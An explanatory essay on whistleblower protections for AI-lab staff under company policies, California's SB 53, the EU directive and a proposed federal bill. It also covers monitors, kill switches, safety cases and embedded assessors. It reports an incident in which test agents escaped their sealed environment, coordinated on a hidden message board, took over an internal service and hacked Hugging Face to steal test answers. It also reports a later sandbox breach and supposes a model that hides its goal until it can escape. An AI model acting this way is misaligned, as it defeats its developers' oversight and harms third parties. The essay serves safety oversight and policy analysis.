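Only OpenAI had published a policy at the time. Anthropic published its partial policy that December. Another company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, though AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, wouldn't name the company.

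The case for the first level, publishing the policy, is strong. A policy describes who receives a report and how long they have to respond, which is of no use to a competitor. Once it is public, anyone can point out its gaps, as AIWI did with OpenAI's. A dissenter would learn more from the second level, publishing whistleblowing statistics, which 54% of the 70 companies in a Dutch study already do. But these statistics can be hard to interpret, because a company with no reports may have no problems or may have employees who are too afraid to report them.

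### Dangers that break no law

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct. An employee who reveals that her company lied to investors can rely on a statute, but a researcher who reports that a model sometimes skips a safety check usually can't, because no general law forbids a company from releasing such a model.

Breaking a voluntary safety policy is not in itself illegal. AIWI explained in the comments on its campaign post that someone who reports such a breach has legal protection only if the company has turned its promise into a right that employees can enforce in court. Most American technology workers are employed "at will", which means the company can dismiss them for almost any reason the law doesn't forbid, and a promise in a policy may not change that.

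A dissenter can sometimes connect a danger to an existing law. If the company has told investors that it tests every safeguard before release, and it doesn't, securities law could apply. In *Digital Realty*, the Supreme Court ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, protects whistleblowers from retaliation only if they have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission, so someone who told only her boss would not have that protection.

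Money can also encourage employees to report outside their company first, though companies ask them to start internally. The Justice Department pays awards for information about some corporate crimes, but only if it doesn't already have that information. The law firm Debevoise explains in *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) that this makes employees more likely to report to the department without telling their company.

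### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and partly closes the gap. Its whistleblower rules work like this:

- Companies: they apply to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.
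- People: they protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents.
- Subjects: the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the Act, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.
- Recipients: the employee may tell the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem.

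A catastrophic risk is roughly one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute in one of a few ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

The larger companies must also run an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report to their officers and directors every quarter. AIWI found neither timetable in OpenAI's policy, though OpenAI may follow both in practice.

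Eleven skipped checks probably don't meet this standard. They might if the researcher could show that the model will control something many lives depend on, and that it skips the check often. An engineer on the product team who found the same flaw might have no protection, because assessing such risks isn't part of their job.

She may do better to look for a violation. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety framework they publish under it, so breaking a promise in that framework can be illegal and carry a penalty of up to $1 million. She needs to check which document contains the promise. Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53 and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. If she reports a breach of the voluntary policy alone, she might therefore be able to use Anthropic's anonymous channel but not be protected by the Act.

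An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, ask the court for an order to stop it and recover legal fees if she wins. She first has to show that her report contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons. This burden of proof would help employees in disputes over the reason for a dismissal, like Ryan Beiermeister's. But the Act covers only some reports, and her objection to ChatGPT's "adult mode" probably wouldn't have qualified.

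According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, Illinois has closely matching protections in SB 315.

### Protection in the European Union

The EU's Whistleblowing Directive protects people who report breaches of many kinds of EU law, including, since August 2026, the AI Act, according to Longterm Wiki. The directive covers far more people than SB 53, including former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers, shareholders and those who help a whistleblower. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months.

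A whistleblower's report still has to concern a breach of law, but the AI Act makes more conduct a breach. It requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in this group. So a company that refuses to investigate a serious danger may be breaking the law. The EU's AI Office has run a secure reporting tool since November 2025.

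The directive can also protect someone who goes to the press, which SB 53 does not. According to the summary in OpenAI's policy for its European staff, the whistleblower must either have reported through the proper channels and seen no appropriate action in time, or reasonably believe one of three things: that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, that the authority would expose them to retaliation, or that someone may destroy the evidence. The researcher can't wait three months when the launch is in two weeks, so she would have to rely on the danger being imminent, and a court might disagree that it was.

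If a whistleblower suffers harm at work after making a report, the employer has to prove that it had other, justified reasons for its actions. Whistleblowers are also entitled to compensation. But a researcher employed in San Francisco probably couldn't use these rights to challenge a dismissal, even if her company sells its model in Europe.

### The proposed federal law

In May 2025 Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the Senate, with some bipartisan support. It would apply nationwide and protect people who report lawbreaking or serious dangers to public safety, public health or national security. Iskander Haykel of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told Transformer that even the idea of public health might not clearly cover unusual risks, such as an extremely persuasive AI system.

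Congress had not passed the bill by January 2026, according to AIWI, and there has been no sign of its passage since. If it does not become law before the new Congress meets in January 2027, a member of Congress will have to reintroduce it.

No lawsuit under SB 53's whistleblower rules, or under the directive as it applies to the AI Act, seems to have become public. The closest case in the Future of Life Institute's records is a British employment claim by a Google DeepMind engineer, who says the company unfairly dismissed him after he protested its military AI work for Israel. Google denies dismissing him for his opinions. Until a court decides a case, nobody knows how specific a danger has to be before SB 53 protects the person who reports it.

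### What secrecy has to protect

AI companies have legitimate reasons for secrecy. A rival that learned how a new model works could save months of research, and a foreign government could use a description of weak security to steal the model. OpenAI (2026) cites national security as a reason its confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former staff to reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects. Drew reports in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have also lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets.

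How far this argument goes depends on what an outsider would need to know to understand the concern.

| Concern | What an outsider would need to know | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|
| The company skipped a test it had publicly promised | Which test, and when the model launched | None |
| An exit agreement punishes criticism | The wording of the clause | None |
| A safety team did not get the computing power it was promised | The fraction it received | Few, if the company's total stays private |
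| A model skips safety checks when nobody seems to be watching | How often, with an invented example | Few, though it may reveal an unreleased model |
| Weak security could let a government steal a model | Where the weakness is | National security, until the company fixes it |
| A new design makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor | How the design works | A valuable trade secret |

Most of these concerns could be explained in public without revealing a design or helping a thief. Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign his exit agreement, for example, exposed a contract clause but no technical information. But confidentiality agreements often cover much more than trade secrets, so an employee might break one by revealing that a test never took place. A company could reduce this problem by publishing a list of safety facts that staff may always share, such as whether it completed each promised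 test before a launch.

The argument for secrecy is much stronger for the last two concerns, but it applies only to telling the public. Employees could still tell a regulator, which OpenAI's own policy allows. However, a state Attorney General's office may have nobody who can judge whether a new design makes a model harder to monitor.

AIWI's Third Opinion partly solves this problem by letting insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential details. The researcher could ask how worrying it would be if a model skipped a check in 3% of unobserved tasks. But an expert can't check the eleven records without seeing them, so for that she would need someone outside management who already has permission to see them, such as an embedded assessor.

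## Incidents, tests and outside assessors as evidence for a concern

An outsider who could check the eleven records would give the researcher external validation, as Marshall's trials did for his theory of ulcers. OpenAI's staff got validation from an incident in July 2026, when the company's own models attacked another firm. We can compare how OpenAI treated much the same danger before and after outsiders could see it.

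### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran the tests in an environment sealed off from the internet, with some safeguards turned off to measure the models' full ability. The models got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, to look for the answers to the test problems instead of solving them. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this.

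Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own tests four days later and told the public on 21 July.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that some staff had seen signs of trouble more than six weeks before the break-in. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents left notes for one another, and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June, during a cyberattack test, a security alert led responders to such a message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop.

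A week later, the agents' activity crashed the internal service they were using for notes. Responders found that agents had taken control of the service, so they shut it down and fixed the weaknesses they knew about. The tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

The responders investigated the alert and, after the crash, changed the system. But the leaders of incident response didn't know about the message board or see why it mattered. OpenAI repaired a service and went back to testing, much as NASA treated foam loss as a repair job between flights. The company concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

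Nobody is known to have argued for stopping the tests and been overruled. But the New York Times reported in September that employees had warned executives about security and monitoring before agents escaped. If both accounts are right, executives had received a general warning but didn't know about the sightings that supported it, which the responders had taken for a technical fault. Somebody who knew about both the warning and the sightings could have made a much stronger case than either group did.

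### Two pauses

On 20 July, before its role became public, OpenAI blocked all runs of the test. It also paused research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use the internet, and reviewed each one before letting it resume. By 25 July it had stopped all work with the research model.

A broader change followed in August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold. OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which now uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If the monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

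Under the August rule, a run stops unless somebody can show that it is safe to continue, whereas the June test continued because responders saw no need to stop it.

The rule did not work smoothly the first time it was needed. On 20 September an agent in a training run that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. A monitor caught it and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run, which was expected to stop automatically, did not. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying that this led to confusion about whether the run should have stopped. Staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

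OpenAI abandoned that model and paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. Sam Altman wrote on X that the company was adding resources and would be as transparent as possible, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*.

The September escape did far less damage than the one in July, yet OpenAI responded by stopping more of its work, perhaps partly because it had written down why it believed the run was safe. Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026) quotes the company as saying that this argument assumed the model could not reach the live internet. The chatbot's reply that Paris is the capital of France showed that the assumption was false. Staff were also more alert after July, so the written argument doesn't fully explain the response. But a dissenter will usually find it easier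 to disprove one written assumption than to prove that a whole project is dangerous.

A written argument of this kind is called a safety case. On 28 September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, though it described the standards of aviation and nuclear power as a goal. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, a Russian news report, says any research job in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety case.

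In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said that frontier models now train without live internet access. The company had also built a central system to halt a job within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the models' output also stops if the system itself breaks down. This fixes the mechanical failure in September, but people still have to decide quickly to stop a run, and in June they decided not to.

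### How much the incident explains

Staff, journalists and politicians were all putting pressure on OpenAI during these months. The table sets each change beside what else was happening.

| What OpenAI did | What had just happened | Other pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked the test, 20 July | It discovered its own agents' role | Very little, since outsiders did not know |
| Restricted work on its model Astra, 7 August | An internal test of Astra | Press criticism, a staff letter, a bill in Congress |
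| Announced a two-week pause, 18 August | The incident and the Astra test | The same |
| Paused again, 20 September to 1 October | A second escape | Coxon's resignation, executives' calls to slow down |
| Named four outside assessors, 16 November | Anthropic had brought in assessors | A White House agreement, a lawsuit by California |

The incident clearly caused the first change. The cause of the August pause is less clear. OpenAI cited both the incident and the Astra test as reasons in its announcement, but told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

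The outside pressure was partly a result of the incident. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes how two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the break-in as an example. The next day, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported calls for fuller disclosure from experts including Helen Toner, who runs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. The Pacing the Frontier statement came out four days later. We can't simply separate the effects of this pressure from those of the incident, because the incident gave everyone else an example to cite.

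Every major AI lab had reported cyber incidents by mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), but only OpenAI paused. Anthropic said its safeguards already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. The difference suggests that an incident alone isn't enough to make a company pause, although the other labs' incidents may have been less serious.

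Rivalry and politics probably explain more of OpenAI's decision to admit assessors. On 12 September, Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic made a similar pledge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying the assessments also support its commitments under an agreement with the White House. The California lawsuit can't have started the process, because assessors were negotiating with OpenAI before it dismissed Mikita Balesni in October.

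### Evidence an insider can create before any harm

Without waiting for an incident, a dissenter can build a demonstration that others can repeat, agree on a test and what would count as failing it, or get a critical review published.

A demonstration may not persuade managers if it leaves out the product's normal protections. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to take over the systems around it. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. A manager could fairly conclude that a result from the model alone exaggerates the danger to customers.

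The researcher should therefore run her long tasks both with and without those protections, and she will need many more runs with them. Suppose the model skips the check in 3% of tasks without the protections and 0.03% with them. In 300 runs with the protections, she would have a more than 90% chance of seeing no skipped checks. She would need about 10,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Yet if customers give the protected model a million such tasks a day, it will skip about 300 checks a day.

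Agreeing on the test beforehand helped change a development decision in August 2026. OpenAI's April 2025 framework committed it to having safeguards in place during development, not just before release, if a model reached a "Critical" level of danger. In August 2026, its staff tested Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level. The company slowed work on Astra and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

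The evaluators only had to show that they could not rule out that Astra was dangerous. Roger Boisjoly was similarly uncertain about the O-rings, but no rule made his uncertainty a reason to delay the launch.

The June alert failed to stop a test at the same company less than six weeks before the decision on Astra. Both findings concerned models with strong hacking skills. The June evidence was in one way stronger, because the agents had done something they shouldn't have. But it went to on-call responders who had to judge whether it was serious, while the Astra result went to people who had to compare it with a written threshold. The incident also happened between the two findings and made everyone readier to act. We would know more about the threshold's effect if a model had reached it when there had been no recent incident.

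Outside reviews of a company's risk assessment can also help dissenters before any harm occurs. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic gave it unredacted internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR tried to mark each conclusion that relied on evidence the public couldn't see. A dissenter can cite a published review like this without revealing anything confidential, and can ask whether the company has dealt with the criticisms in it.

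Such a review is easiest to arrange when everyone expects the risk to be low. A company that expects an alarming result has more reason to choose a friendly reviewer or share less information. The reviewer also needs candid interviews with staff, who may hold back if their managers know who said what.

### Assessors inside the companies

Since October, both companies have gone further by letting assessors work inside them. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had employee-like access, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. OpenAI then named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers; Transluce, a non-profit that investigates model behaviour; and Goodfire, which examines the calculations inside models.

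| | Access | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like, for six people | Its own reports, which Anthropic can't veto but can narrowly redact |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training records and staff, for six people over four months | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and saved versions from the largest reinforcement learning run | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
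| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected alignment tests, for six weeks | Results on released models only |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Internal models, mainly to monitor and debug training | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's arrangements fall well short of what Altman promised. Transluce, one of the assessors, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, called Altman's promise an overstatement that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

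Short visits also limit what assessors can find. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, had six days on site to investigate the July incident, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave most of the analysis to AI agents, whose output often left out key details or was wrong. An employee who knew where to look could have saved them a lot of time.

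Whether employees may approach the assessors therefore matters a great deal. OpenAI keeps a list of staff who can talk to Apollo. If someone not on the list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can ask to add people, but a dissenter who wants to keep her managers from finding out can't rely on this route. The assessors also can't see OpenAI's internal Slack messages. METR's six assessors at Anthropic are probably easier to approach, though a dissenter there should still confirm in writing what she may tell them.

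Apollo also can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so. An approved employee would therefore do better to tell Apollo which training run to examine than to describe what she saw there, because Apollo can then find the evidence itself.

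Transluce could be more useful to the researcher with eleven records. She complains that the standard tests are too short, and Transluce is checking how well OpenAI's alignment tests cover bad behaviour. The board's Safety and Security Committee will get Transluce's findings unredacted, and Transluce can also take concerns straight to the committee, which OpenAI's reporting policy doesn't let employees do. She would still need permission to talk to Transluce, and its six weeks begin in early December, which may be too late for her launch.

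None of these assessors can order a delay. METR can only publish what it finds, whereas a bank examiner works for a regulator that can fine or close a bank. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four projects at OpenAI checks whether the company keeps its own safety commitments, which is what many dissenters would most like an outsider to confirm. He still thinks the projects are worthwhile and the assessors well chosen.

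### Dangers without a small warning

OpenAI had a series of warnings that caused unusually little damage. Agents misbehaved in May and June without doing much harm, and even the break-in did not affect OpenAI's customers or, as far as Hugging Face could tell, any public models.

Some dangers may not appear in a mild form first. A model whose goal was to escape human control might behave well in every test until it could succeed, so its first visible failure could be irreversible. The 35-second stop would not help if the model had already copied itself elsewhere.

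Learning from incidents is risky even when most of them are mild. Suppose one incident in fifty is catastrophic and a company needs ten incidents before it fixes the underlying problem. The chance that at least one of the ten is catastrophic is about 18%. If the company fixes the problem after two incidents, the chance is about 4%. Acting on early warnings therefore greatly reduces the risk but can't eliminate it, because the first incident may be catastrophic.

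A safety case is meant to deal with this by requiring evidence before a run starts, but the people who write it can overlook something, as OpenAI's staff did in September. If a danger has never occurred, a dissenter may only be able to argue that one of the assumptions is weak. Managers may ask her for an example, but there may not be one until it is too late.

### Commitments that companies withdraw

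A company can also stop acting on a concern it once accepted. Anthropic's pledge to pause gave staff a rule they could hold the company to, but the company dropped the pledge in February 2026, citing its competitors. If a rival will soon release an equally dangerous model, a pause may not make the public any safer, and the more careful company falls behind. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) relays a report that some investors wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings, but nothing connects those investors with the February decision.

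Anthropic's argument about competitors is fairly strong for dangers that any company's model would create, such as helping a stranger plan an attack, but much weaker for accidents inside a company. If OpenAI had stopped its tests in June, its agents would not have broken into Hugging Face in July, whatever its rivals were doing. A dissenter who hears this argument should ask which kind of danger the company has in mind.

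About two months after Altman promised employee-like access, OpenAI announced something narrower. Neither company had to break a law or dismantle anything to change course. OpenAI's system for halting research jobs would be harder to remove, because engineers have connected it to every research job that runs a model. Its monitoring would be easier to cut, because it uses a lot of computing power every day and a manager could save some by checking a little less. Staff would probably notice a cut before outsiders did, so they should ask OpenAI to publish how much of its training it monitors.
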